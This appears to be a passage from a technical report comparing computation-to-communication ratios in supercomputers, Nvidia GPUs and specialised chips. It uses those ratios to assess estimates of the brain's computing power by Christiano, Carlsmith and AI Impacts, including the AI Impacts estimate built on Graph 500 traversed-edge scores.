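Boyle and colleagues sum up twenty years of change as a rise from about one FLOP per byte to about ten for memory and about a thousand for the interconnect. The end points fit this summary, but the rise between them was very uneven. BlueGene/Q and Titan date from the same year, yet their interconnect ratios differ by a factor of 30. Fugaku, which was the world's fastest computer when Boyle and colleagues wrote, had a lower ratio than Titan did nine years earlier.

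Some of the rise comes from a change in what a node is. BlueGene/L spread its arithmetic over many weak nodes. A Frontier node has about 32,000 times the arithmetic speed of a BlueGene/L node and about 95 times the interconnect bandwidth, but it contains several processors, and traffic over the fast connections between them doesn't count as interconnect traffic. A powerful node can also hold a larger piece of the grid, which needs less communication per operation because only points near its edge have to be sent to a neighbour. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge this but still regard the interconnect as the part of the computer that has fallen furthest behind.

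They also measured their simulation running on a node with four Nvidia A100 processors. It ran at 10^13 FLOP/s and exchanged 1.8×10^11 bytes a second with other nodes, or about 56 FLOP per byte. Perlmutter's nodes, which have the same four processors, have a peak ratio of 194. The simulation used 32-bit arithmetic, for which the peak ratio is even higher, so multiplying the bytes it exchanged by the peak ratio would overestimate its computation at least threefold.

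### Graphics processors and precision

Summit, listed in the table above, gets most of its speed from the six V100s in each node. The V100 is also the processor in Carlsmith's comparison with the brain. It performs about 8 FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth at 64-bit precision and about 140 at 16-bit precision.

The wires are the same in both cases, but a 16-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 64-bit number, so each byte moved carries four times as many numbers. The remaining factor of four or five comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced with the V100 to multiply small matrices in a single step. The original version could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, or 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

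The table below gives Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, without the doubling Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero. "Links" are NVLink connections, which join processors within one machine, and their bandwidth includes both directions.

| Processor | Year | Peak, 10^12 FLOP/s | Memory, 10^12 bytes/s | Links, 10^12 bytes/s | FLOP per byte, memory | FLOP per byte, links |
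|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 29 | 130 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 140 | 420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 0.60 | 150 | 520 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.90 | 300 | 1,100 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.80 | 0.90 | 210 | 1,100 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 8.00 | 1.80 | 280 | 1,250 |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponential curves to the fastest GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed at 16 bits grew by 68.7 per cent a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6 per cent, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth grew by about 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. The ratio grew by 21.8 per cent a year at 32 bits and by only 7.3 per cent at 64 bits.

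The 16-bit trend overstates growth since 2017. Doubling every 2.6 years would have made the ratio eight times higher on the B300 than on the V100, but it only doubled. Most of the long-run growth came in one step, when Tensor Cores raised the ratio almost fivefold between the P100 and the V100, and the fitted curve spreads that increase over the surrounding years. The ratio then fell by about 30 per cent from the H100 to the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory.

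The ratio for links has risen more steadily. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research proposal for a new kind of memory system, puts the increase at about 2.5 times from the A100 to the GB300, which uses the same generation of chip as the B300. *Computation vs. Communication Scaling for Future Transformers on Future Hardware* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2023) cites a twelvefold improvement in computation alongside a twofold improvement in network bandwidth.

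Precision can affect the memory ratio more than the year or the model does. The B300 reaches 4.5×10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 14×10^15 at 4 bits, so its ratio is about 560 or 1,750 instead of 280. Precision also changes how manufacturers compare. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's fastest processor of 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64 bits but only 12 per cent faster at 16 bits, with similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia had cut back its 64-bit circuits because AI programs hardly use them, while AMD had kept its own.

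Carlsmith's question of how much computing power would be enough to match the brain leaves open how precise the arithmetic has to be. Without a view on precision, someone could use a B300's specifications to defend any ratio of operations to bytes moved from below 1 to nearly 2,000.

### Why the ratio rises with distance

In both tables of recent machines, a processor does more arithmetic for each byte it can send to another processor than for each byte it can exchange with memory. This is because the time a signal needs to travel along a wire depends mainly on the wire's length relative to its thickness, so shrinking a wire in every dimension leaves the delay about the same. Shrinking has therefore improved transistors more than wires. Chip designers can use many short, thin wires but only a few long ones, which have to be thick.

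Boyle and colleagues estimate that an off-chip connection carrying 100 gigabits a second costs pennies as copper tracks on a circuit board, just under $100 as a copper cable and about $1,000 as an optical cable. Connections longer than about two metres mostly have to be optical. A supercomputer's interconnect ratio therefore depends as much on prices as on physics. IBM kept BlueGene/Q's ratio low by building the network connections and the switch into the processor chip, which cut their cost from over $1,000 per node to a few dollars.

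Geometry has a similar effect at the edge of a chip, where connections to memory and other chips must attach. Li and colleagues point out that quadrupling a chip's area makes room for four times as much arithmetic but only doubles its edge length. If bandwidth grows in proportion to the edge, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth doubles, even if designers haven't concluded that programs need less data.

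The same thing happens when engineers join processors together. Each processor in Carnegie Mellon's Warp machine, one of Kung's examples, performed 10 million operations a second and exchanged 20 million four-byte words a second with its neighbours, or 0.125 FLOP per byte. The processors stood in a row, and only the two at the ends could communicate with the outside. A row of ten could therefore perform 100 million operations a second while exchanging the same 20 million words with the outside, or 1.25 FLOP per byte. A row of a hundred would reach 12.5 FLOP per byte, a hundred times the ratio for one processor, without any change to the individual processors or their programs.

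A ratio of computation to bytes moved is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what lies inside the boundary the bytes cross. Memory ratios describe traffic over a few centimetres, while interconnect ratios describe traffic across a room. Christiano's short-distance and long-distance figures for the brain differ by a factor of 100, and each needs a ratio suited to its distance.

### Machines for other kinds of work

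Machines that specialise in a single job show how far apart ratios can be.

| Machine | Traffic counted | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Network switch | data passing through | almost none |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ server, 2000s | memory, 64-bit | 0.33 |
| Intel Xeon server, 2000s | memory, 64-bit | 6.7 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | on-chip memory, 16-bit | about 6 at most |
| Nvidia B300 | memory, 16-bit | 280 |
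| Bitcoin-mining chip | incoming data | about 10^11 (integer operations) |

A network switch reads the address on each packet and forwards the contents unchanged. Some newer designs also do a little arithmetic. Li and colleagues propose a chip that would connect several processors to a shared memory and add up numbers as they arrive. One addition per 16-bit number is half a FLOP per byte, which is still lower than every ratio in the table except those of the ordinary switch and the Sun server.

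The WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is a single chip almost as large as the silicon wafer it is cut from. Its 44×10^9 bytes of memory sit beside the arithmetic circuits instead of around the edge of the chip. By the company's figures, it performs up to 1.25×10^17 FLOP/s and its memory delivers 2.1×10^16 bytes a second. That is about 6 FLOP per byte, roughly a fiftieth of the ratio for the Nvidia processors it competes with. Both are used to run neural networks but are wired differently, so the job alone does not determine the ratio either.

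A Bitcoin-mining chip receives an 80-byte summary of recent transactions and repeatedly scrambles it by a fixed procedure, changing the number in one four-byte field each time, until the result meets a target. The field can hold 4.3 billion different numbers, and each attempt takes several thousand integer operations, so trying them all takes more than 10^13 operations on 80 bytes of input.

The switch and the mining chip fit the idea that designers balance computation against communication, since powerful arithmetic circuits in a switch would waste money, and so would a fast network connection on a mining chip. But they show that the balanced ratio can be almost anything when the job is narrow enough. The ratios vary less among machines that people buy for a mixture of jobs. The memory ratios in the tables run from about 0.15 to 15 at 64 bits over some thirty years, and from 140 to 300 at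 16 bits since Tensor Cores appeared. Using such a range for the brain requires arguing that the brain's mixture of jobs resembles theirs.

### What a language model uses

Even when one machine runs one kind of program, the ratio in use can be far from the peak. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies a list of numbers by one large matrix of weights after another. With a single user, Kung found this job impossible to rebalance with more memory, because the processor uses each weight only once after fetching it.

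Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FASTGRPO*, a method for speeding up the training of language models, work out the intensity. Let B be the number of texts the processor is extending at once, D_in and D_out the dimensions of the weight matrix, and s the bytes per number. The multiplication takes 2 × B × D_in × D_out operations. The bytes moved are s × (B × D_in + D_in × D_out + B × D_out), for the inputs, the weights and the outputs. When B is much smaller than the matrix dimensions, the weights account for nearly all the traffic, and

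arithmetic intensity ≈ 2B / s.

At 16 bits per weight, s is 2 and the intensity equals B. With one user, the chip performs one operation per byte. An H100 could perform about 300 per byte, so it runs at a third of one per cent of its peak. A model with seven billion weights occupies 14×10^9 bytes. The H100 can read all of them about 240 times a second, so a single user receives at most about 240 tokens a second.

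Extending many texts together, called batching, adds almost no traffic at first because each weight is fetched once and used for every text in the batch. A hundred users can share the processor and each still receive nearly 240 tokens a second. By the full formula, an H100's arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 345 texts when the weight matrices are 4,096 numbers on a side. Zhang and colleagues measure the turning point instead, because the details of the software and the chip's internal memory make it hard to calculate. Lattice physicists use the same technique when they solve several sets of equations at once. By Boyle and colleagues' figures, this raises the intensity of one of their standard calculations from 0.7 to 2.8 FLOP per byte.

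Batching has limits. The processor must also fetch a record of each user's conversation so far, which it cannot reuse for other users. This traffic grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations. Many recent models also use only a small fraction of their weights for each token (DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95 per cent inactive), so each weight is used for fewer of the texts in a batch.

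A processor can also reuse weights across the tokens of a single text if it has all the tokens in advance, as it does when reading a user's question. For the Chinese model Qwen3, Li and colleagues find that writing the answer takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the question. They argue from such figures that manufacturers are building processors with too much arithmetic capacity for future workloads. They are promoting their own design, and their evidence that it would do better comes from simulations, but the mismatch follows from the formula whether or not their design is better.

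Programmers can use the idle arithmetic through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, but this matters little when most of the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. The waste is harmful in large batches, where Zhang and colleagues found that settings tuned for one text slowed generation. They also observed that a batch shrinks as shorter answers finish. The longest answer is typically three to five times as long as the shortest, so the processor ends up working on little more than one text. Their program therefore checks more guesses per text as the batch shrinks, which keeps the intensity near the processor's turning point. Together with continual retraining of the small model, this made training 2.35 to 2.72 times as fast overall.

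In this case the program was adapted to the machine, whereas the argument from balance assumes that designers adapt the machine to its programs. The ratio of computation to communication also depends on how engineers divide training among processors. Pati and colleagues calculate that when each layer of a model is split among more processors, the number of operations per byte sent between processors falls in proportion. Splitting a layer 64 ways instead of 8 cuts the ratio to an eighth, though the model and its total arithmetic are the same.

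An H100 fetches about 3.35×10^12 bytes a second from memory whether it is serving one user or 300. It performs about 3×10^12 FLOP/s with one user and close to 10^15 with 300, so someone who could measure only the memory traffic couldn't tell the two cases apart.

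## Estimates from comparing the brain with a graphics processor

Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 graphics processor. Carlsmith sets out the comparison in a table like the one below.

| | V100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s to and from its memory | 10^11 bytes/s between nearby neurons |
| Long-distance communication | 3×10^11 bytes/s to and from other chips | 10^9 bytes/s across the brain |
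| Computation | 10^14 FLOP/s | unknown |

The V100 moves ten times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. Christiano's rule is that if two computers are about equal in one respect, and nobody can measure another, the median guess should be that they are about equal there too. Since the V100 moves more data than the brain, it probably performs at least as much computation, which puts the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

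This is a limit on a median guess. Half the probability lies above the median, so the comparison does not rule out a brain that performs 10^16 FLOP/s. Christiano also made the guess conditional on knowing nothing else about the brain. If other methods gave a higher figure for the brain's computation, he would still count the V100's lead as evidence, because he thinks estimates of communication are plausibly more robust.

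Christiano chose which kinds of bandwidth to compare by looking at how much stored information each kind of connection can reach. Open Philanthropy's notes give no figures for this step, but they can be estimated. Short-distance connections give a neuron access to about 10 million others. If each of those has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each synapse stores one byte, together they hold 10^10 to 10^11 bytes, comparable to the 3×10^10 bytes in a V100's memory. Long-distance connections reach the rest of the brain, much as the links between V100s reach the memory of a whole cluster.

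The match is good, but it pairs a V100 with only 10 million neurons, whereas the 10^11 bytes/s in the table is the traffic of all 10^11 neurons in the brain. Ten million neurons sending 10 bits a second each produce about 10^7 bytes/s, so a V100 has roughly 100,000 times the bandwidth of the neurons whose synapses it could store. Comparing one V100 with the whole brain makes the bandwidth gap look much smaller and leaves out a large gap in memory.

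### Scaling the V100 down

The comparison uses the fact that the V100 is ahead but not how far ahead it is. A proportional estimate uses both:

brain FLOP/s = machine FLOP/s × (brain bandwidth / machine bandwidth).

Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith does this calculation, but their figures are enough for it. The V100 can perform 100 FLOP for each byte it can move to or from memory, and multiplying that ratio by 10^11 bytes per second gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. The V100 can perform about 333 FLOP for each byte it can exchange with other chips, and multiplying that ratio by 10^9 bytes per second gives about 3×10^11 FLOP/s.

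These results differ by a factor of 30 because the brain's traffic falls a hundredfold from short to long distances, while the V100's bandwidth falls only about threefold. A tenth of a V100 would match the brain's short-distance bandwidth and have 30 times its long-distance bandwidth. A three-hundredth would match the brain only over long distances, with a thirtieth of the bandwidth needed over short ones. Since the communication method is meant to estimate how much computing power would be enough, 10^13 is the more defensible figure.

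Better measurements of the brain would affect the two calculations differently. Axon traffic probably lies between a few times 10^9 and 2×10^11 bytes/s. Across that range, the proportional estimate runs from about 3×10^11 to 2×10^13 FLOP/s. Christiano's comparison still gives 10^14 FLOP/s or less, because the V100's bandwidth exceeds axon traffic even at the top of the range. Errors in the neuroscience are therefore unlikely to change this result, but the result also reflects little information about the brain.

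The proportional estimate is hard to reconcile with the mechanistic one. A ten-bit spike is 1.25 bytes, so at 100 FLOP per byte the proportional estimate assigns it 125 FLOP. The spike reaches 1,000 synapses or more, so each arrival gets at most 0.125 FLOP. Carlsmith's mechanistic method assigns each arrival between 1 and 100 FLOP. A new measurement of the firing rate would not close this gap, because it would change both estimates by nearly the same factor.

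### Repeating the comparison with other machines

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 graphics processor, is far more powerful than the V100. Nvidia lists 1.6×10^20 FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for an installation of 40,000 Rubin processors, or 4×10^15 FLOP/s each. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) gives each processor's bandwidth as 1.92×10^13 bytes/s to memory and 3×10^12 bytes/s to other processors. The table applies both calculations to both chips.

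| | V100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the brain, short distance | 10 times | 190 times |
| Lead over the brain, long distance | 300 times | 3,000 times |
| Brain's FLOP/s by Christiano's comparison | 10^14 or less | 4×10^15 or less |
| Proportional estimate, short distance | 10^13 | 2×10^13 |
| Proportional estimate, long distance | 3×10^11 | 1.3×10^12 |

Replacing the V100 with Rubin raises the limit fortyfold, from 10^14 to 4×10^15, although the brain is the same. Both limits can be correct, but the higher one is less informative. A rack of 72 Rubin processors would raise the limit to 3×10^17, and the full installation would raise it to 1.6×10^20. The proportional estimates change much less because they depend on the ratio of a chip's computing power to its communication bandwidth, not on its size.

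The most informative limit would come from the smallest machine that still matches the brain's communication bandwidth. An ordinary computer whose memory delivers 10^11 bytes/s matches it over short distances, and a ten-gigabit network cable, which carries 1.25×10^9 bytes/s, matches it over long ones. If the computer's processor performs 10^12 FLOP/s, the same reasoning implies that the brain performs at most 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the result from the V100.

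Christiano knew that the ratios of traditional processors would give very low estimates. He thinks those processors had relatively little arithmetic partly because software is easier to write when a program can operate on anything in memory and the programmer doesn't have to consider communication or divide the work among many units. The brain didn't have to be easy to program, which is some reason to prefer the graphics processor as a model, though it doesn't favor the V100 over Rubin.

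The limit also depends on numerical precision. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 3.3×10^13 FLOP/s for Rubin at 64 bits. The advertised peak at 4 bits, which allows for skipping zeros, is 1,500 times higher.

The ratio can depend on incidental details of a chip's engineering, as a change to Rubin's specifications in September 2026 shows. According to TechRadar's figures, Nvidia lowered the published memory bandwidth from 2.2×10^13 bytes/s and the link bandwidth from 3.6×10^12. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that the links could not carry a clean enough signal at the frequency originally planned. The peak arithmetic speed stayed the same, so the number of FLOP per byte went up. This raised the proportional estimates for the brain by 15 per cent over short distances and 20 per cent over long ones.

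### Adding memory and power

Carlsmith thinks a full version of the argument should compare the brain and the chip in every way possible, and he adds two comparisons. One is memory. He takes the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and cites a finding by Bartol and others that each stores at least 4.7 bits. Rounding up to one byte per synapse gives 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A V100 has 3×10^10 bytes of memory, so storing that much would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of them.

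The other comparison is of power use, which is 300 watts for a V100 and about 20 for a brain. The next table shows what each comparison would imply if the brain's computation differed from the V100's by the same ratio. Carlsmith says only that the memory figure suggests a corresponding increase in the brain's FLOP/s, so the last column is this report's own calculation.

| Basis of comparison | Brain as a multiple of one V100 | Implied FLOP/s |
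|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 1/300 | 3×10^11 |
| Power | 1/15 | 7×10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 1/10 | 10^13 |
| Memory, 10^14 bytes | 3,000 | 3×10^17 |
| Memory, 10^15 bytes | 30,000 | 3×10^18 |

The results span seven orders of magnitude. The brain and the V100 evidently differ in design as well as scale, so an advantage in one respect is weak evidence of an advantage in another. The V100 looks more capable than the brain when only communication is compared, but far less capable when memory is included. A cluster large enough to make up the difference would use between one and nine megawatts.

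Averaging the comparisons does not make the inference reliable, because the result depends on which ones are included. The geometric mean of the four, with memory at the middle of its range, is about 7×10^13 FLOP/s, close to Christiano's limit. Leaving out memory lowers it to 3×10^12 FLOP/s. Adding volume, weight, price or the speed of a single component would change it again, and nothing in the argument determines which comparisons to use.

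The memory comparison also depends heavily on which machine is used. A Rubin GPU has 2.88×10^11 bytes of memory, so 350 to 3,500 of them could store the brain's synapses, and their combined peak would be 1.4×10^18 to 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. This estimate is almost five times the V100 figure, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory. With Moravec's old ratio of one byte for each instruction per second, the same synapses would correspond to only 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

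Power is harder to interpret because using less of it is an advantage. If the brain got as much arithmetic from each joule as a V100, it would perform 7×10^12 FLOP/s. But someone who treats the comparisons as evidence of each designer's skill would infer that the brain is better designed because it runs on a fifteenth of the power. They would therefore raise their estimate of its computation, which has not been measured.

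Dividing the other quantities by power puts the two systems on the same scale. The brain moves 5×10^9 bytes/s per watt over short distances and the V100 moves 3×10^9, which is close given how uncertain the brain figure is. Over long distances, the V100 moves 20 times as much per watt as the brain. The brain has at least 50,000 times as much memory per watt. Of these quantities, only short-distance communication seems to favour the comparison.

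### Fetching a weight for every synaptic event

Some programmers estimate the hardware needed to run a brain based on the synaptic weights a computer has to read from memory. Their estimates are much larger than Christiano's.

Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses, each of which receives one spike a second and has a one-byte weight. Reading a weight for every spike requires a memory bandwidth of 10^14 bytes/s. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, can read about 10^12 bytes/s from its memory, so about 100 cards would be needed. If each spike at a synapse requires one operation, one or two cards could do the arithmetic, since each performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s. Storing all the weights would take the most cards, more than 4,000, because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory.

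Requirements grow further if the program updates every synapse at fixed intervals. With two-byte weights and 200 updates a second, which is roughly the highest rate at which most neurons can fire, the traffic is 4×10^16 bytes/s. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory reads 1.6×10^12 bytes/s, so the program needs 25,000 A100s. If the simulated brain is also learning, the processors have to write the changed weights back, which doubles the number to 50,000.

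At one operation per update, the version without learning performs 2×10^16 operations a second. The 25,000 A100s that run it have a combined peak of nearly 8×10^18 operations a second, so more than 99 per cent of their arithmetic capacity is idle. Reporting that peak as the brain's computing power would count the idle capacity too. Fetching data increases the number of processors needed, but it adds no operations to the calculation.

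The operator could use the idle circuits by running several hundred copies of the same brain in a batch. This would cut the number of processors per brain several hundredfold, though each brain would perform the same operations as before. The saving would last only while the copies had the same weights. Once they began to learn from different experiences, the processors would have to fetch separate weights for each copy.

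The number of chips needed also depends on where designers put the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes the Groq 3, a chip for generating text quickly, which reads about 8×10^13 bytes/s from memory on the chip. Five hundred of them could supply the bandwidth that would otherwise take 25,000 A100s. However, each holds only about 500 megabytes, so storing the weights of 10^14 synapses at two bytes each would take 400,000 chips.

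Graphics processors can also inflate the number of operations itself. They reach their peak speed only when they multiply full matrices, but most pairs of neurons are not connected. If a tenth of the possible connections within each patch of cortex exist, matrices with an entry for every possible connection have 10^15 entries. Processing every entry 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, or 1,000 times the number of synaptic events per second. In the brain, nothing corresponds to 999 of every 1,000 of these multiplications, because either the connection does not exist or no spike has arrived.

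The cluster in Carlsmith's memory comparison would have spare capacity for the same reason. Its 3,000 V100s could perform 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but a brain with 10^14 synaptic events a second would use only 0.03 per cent of that at one operation per event, or 3 per cent at 100. The FLOP/s figure is high because the cluster is sized by memory, and each processor added for its memory also adds arithmetic capacity. This does not prove that the brain performs fewer operations, because the cluster would be fully used if each event were worth 3,000.

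### How much information the synapses hold

A computer that matched the brain might not need to store 10^14 separate weights. Bartol's figure of 4.7 bits per synapse measures how finely synapses differ in size, and they could hold much less useful information than that.

One rough estimate of the cortex's storage capacity starts from GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. These occupy 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and it may be possible to compress them to about 100 gigabytes without much loss. Suppose that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much as any one person knows about the things people write about, such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects, and that a person keeps this sort of knowledge in a tenth of the cortex. That tenth would then hold one gigabyte, and the whole cortex would hold ten gigabytes, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A person who permanently stored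 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about ten gigabytes.

Ten gigabytes would fit on one RTX 4090, which could read all of it 100 times a second. Even that may be more than necessary, because people often fail to remember something until a hint brings it to mind, which suggests that the brain does not consult everything it knows for each thought. If this is right, the number of cards needed falls from 100 to one for bandwidth and from 4,000 to one for storage.

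The estimate depends on two guesses, the factor of 100 and the tenth of the cortex, and errors in them multiply. It also assumes that a model like GPT-3 already contains what human language ability requires. If people are better at reasoning or learning because they store kinds of information that GPT-3 lacks, the model's size is a poor guide to how much people store. If the true figure were 100 gigabytes, it would be too much for the home graphics card but would still fit on a single Rubin processor.

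The most compact way to store information is often not the fastest way to use it. The visual cortex probably contains hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which handles a different part of the view and has to learn separately how to detect edges. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere, which saves memory and bandwidth. But it still has to run the detector at every point of the image, so storing less does not reduce the arithmetic, and unpacking compressed weights before each use would add to it.

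## Estimates from a graph-search benchmark for supercomputers

AI Impacts' figure of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain comes from comparing two rankings of supercomputers. TOP500 ranks machines by the FLOP/s they reach on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of simultaneous equations at 64-bit precision. Graph 500, which began in 2010, ranks them by traversed edges per second (TEPS). If the two scores are proportional, one can convert a TEPS figure for the brain into FLOP/s.

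A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. The benchmark program makes a random list of edges, builds a graph from it and picks 64 starting vertices. From each start it finds all the neighbours, then all of their neighbours that it has not yet reached, and so on, recording which vertex led to which. The score is the number of edges in the searched part of the graph divided by the time taken. Nearly all the work is reading scattered memory addresses and sending short messages between processors, and none of it requires floating-point arithmetic. The benchmark was designed this way because, according to its specification, *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 ("Search") and 2 ("Shortest Path")*, machines designed for three-dimensional physics simulations are poorly suited to data-intensive work, and improving them required a benchmark.

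### Treating the brain as a graph

AI Impacts treats each neuron as a vertex, each synapse as an edge and each synaptic event as the traversal of an edge. On this basis, it estimates the brain's score at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain cannot run the benchmark because nobody knows how to load an arbitrary graph into one. Its score therefore describes its ordinary signaling, while a computer's score is its best test result.

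The largest benchmark graph of 2014 differed from a brain in shape.

| | Benchmark graph | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices or neurons | 2.2×10^12 | 10^11 |
| Edges or synapses | 3.5×10^13 | 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 |
| Average connections per vertex, in both directions | 32 | 3,600 to 6,400 |

AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little. Search time grows roughly with the number of edges, or perhaps with that number times its logarithm, because larger graphs need longer addresses. Under the second formula, the brain's extra synapses would make each traversal take only 5 to 7 per cent longer. Random edges are also hard for a computer to handle because they can lead anywhere, whereas many of the brain's connections are local.

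The formula ignores the messages saved when a neuron has several targets on the same server, since one message can reach them all. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 servers simulates a brain, with the neurons assigned to servers at random. A neuron with 2,000 outgoing synapses has targets on about 865 servers, so it needs only 865 messages for 2,000 deliveries. Placing neighbouring neurons on the same server would reduce the number further. A benchmark vertex with 32 edges has nearly all its neighbours on different servers, so combining messages saves almost nothing. A supercomputer might therefore deliver spikes faster than we would estimate from its TEPS score.

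AI Impacts also assumes that following an edge is similar enough to delivering a spike. One of its researchers expected the two to differ in information content by less than a factor of about two, but had not investigated. Their effects clearly differ, because only the first arrival at a vertex affects the search, whereas every spike that arrives at a neuron can change its voltage, by an amount that depends on the synapse. Since 2017, Graph 500 has also published rankings for a shortest-path search, which gives each edge a length and adds up the lengths along a path. This is closer to what a synapse does, but AI Impacts made its estimate in 2015 and used the simpler search.

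### The eight-machine ratio

The conversion rate comes from AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, which compares the Graph 500 scores of that list's top eight computers with their TOP500 scores. Many of them used only some of their cores (the units that execute instructions) for the graph search. AI Impacts therefore scaled each machine's Linpack speed by the fraction of cores used and called the result "scaled TFLOPS". A machine that reached 1,000 TFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) with all its cores, but used half of them for the search, would have 500 scaled TFLOPS.

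The page lists TEPS scores for five of the eight. The next table combines them with speeds from TOP500 (2014), using Sequoia's speed per core for the other two BlueGene/Q machines. One GTEPS is a billion TEPS.

| Computer | GTEPS | Scaled TFLOPS | GTEPS per scaled TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (BlueGene/Q) | 23,751 | 17,173 | 1.4 |
| K computer | 19,585 | 9,890 | 2.0 |
| Mira (BlueGene/Q) | 14,982 | 8,587 | 1.7 |
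| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | 2,134 | 1.0 |
| Blue Joule (BlueGene/Q) | 1,427 | 716 | 2.0 |

Across all eight, AI Impacts found a median of 1.9 GTEPS per scaled TFLOPS, a mean of 1.7 and a variance of 0.14, so the standard deviation was about a fifth of the mean. As a rough check on smaller hardware, it cites a graphics processor with about 10^9 TEPS and 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1 GTEPS per TFLOPS.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the machines are so alike. AI Impacts notes that BlueGene/Qs dominated the top of the list, and IBM had given that model an unusually fast network for its arithmetic speed. AI Impacts also warns that choosing machines from the top of Graph 500 may bias the ratio, and that the ratio may differ for larger or smaller computers. It says it had not thoroughly checked whether FLOP/s rises in proportion to cores.

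The last of these problems is serious for Tianhe-2. Each of its 16,000 nodes has 24 ordinary cores and 171 simpler ones on accelerator cards, which supply most of the arithmetic. The search used the ordinary cores of 8,192 nodes and left the accelerators idle. Those cores are 6 per cent of all the cores in the machine, so AI Impacts counted 6 per cent of its Linpack speed. If it had counted the full speed of those 8,192 nodes, which are about half the machine, the ratio would have been 0.12 instead of 1.0.

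### Converting the brain's score

At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS, each TEPS corresponds to

10^12 / (1.9×10^9) ≈ 526 FLOP/s.

Multiplying by the two ends of the brain's range gives

526 × 0.18×10^14 ≈ 0.9×10^16 FLOP/s

526 × 6.4×10^14 ≈ 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* publishes this range. Its text gives the mean of 1.7, but its calculation uses the median. Using the mean would raise both ends by about 12 per cent. The factor of 36 between the ends comes entirely from the count of synaptic events, because AI Impacts treats the conversion rate as exact. AI Impacts says that the result depends on the ratio being similar in brains and computers, and that it has not investigated how similar the two ratios are likely to be.

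### The ratio in newer machines

In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 graphics processors took first place on Graph 500. Nvidia reports a score of 4.1×10^14 TEPS on a graph with 35 trillion edges, so each search took less than a tenth of a second. The score is Nvidia's own figure, but RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for "Fugaku" (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Fugaku, the previous leader, fell to second place. The cluster's score is well into the upper half of AI Impacts' range for the brain, while the best computer in 2015 barely reached the bottom of that range.

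The table below repeats the conversion with this cluster and four machines from Graph 500's June 2025 list. Fugaku's Linpack speed is from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and is scaled by number of cores, using AI Impacts' method. The speeds for Frontier and Aurora are from IT Brief New Zealand and are unscaled, which makes their ratios slightly too high.

| Computer | Speed used | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
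|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' median, 2014 | Linpack | 526 | 0.9×10^16 to 3.4×10^17 |
| Fugaku | Linpack | 2,100 | 4×10^16 to 1.3×10^18 |
| Aurora | Linpack | 15,000 | 3×10^17 to 9×10^18 |
| Frontier | Linpack | 46,000 | 8×10^17 to 3×10^19 |
| 8,192 H100s | 64-bit peak | 1,300 | 2×10^16 to 9×10^17 |
| 8,192 H100s | 16-bit peak | 20,000 | 4×10^17 to 1.3×10^19 |
| One 64-core server | 64-bit peak | 1.2 | 2×10^13 to 7×10^14 |

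Excluding the single server, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS varies by a factor of almost 90. The two H100 rows describe the same run of the same program, yet the second ratio is fifteen times the first, because an H100's advertised peak is 67×10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits and 989×10^12 at 16 bits. The 64-bit figure also depends on which of the chip's circuits are counted. The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* uses 14×10^18 FLOP/s for 550,000 H100s, or about 25×10^12 each, which is roughly the speed of a slower version of the chip when its matrix circuits aren't counted. That figure would give 510 FLOP/s per TEPS, which is very close to AI Impacts' 526, but only by coincidence.

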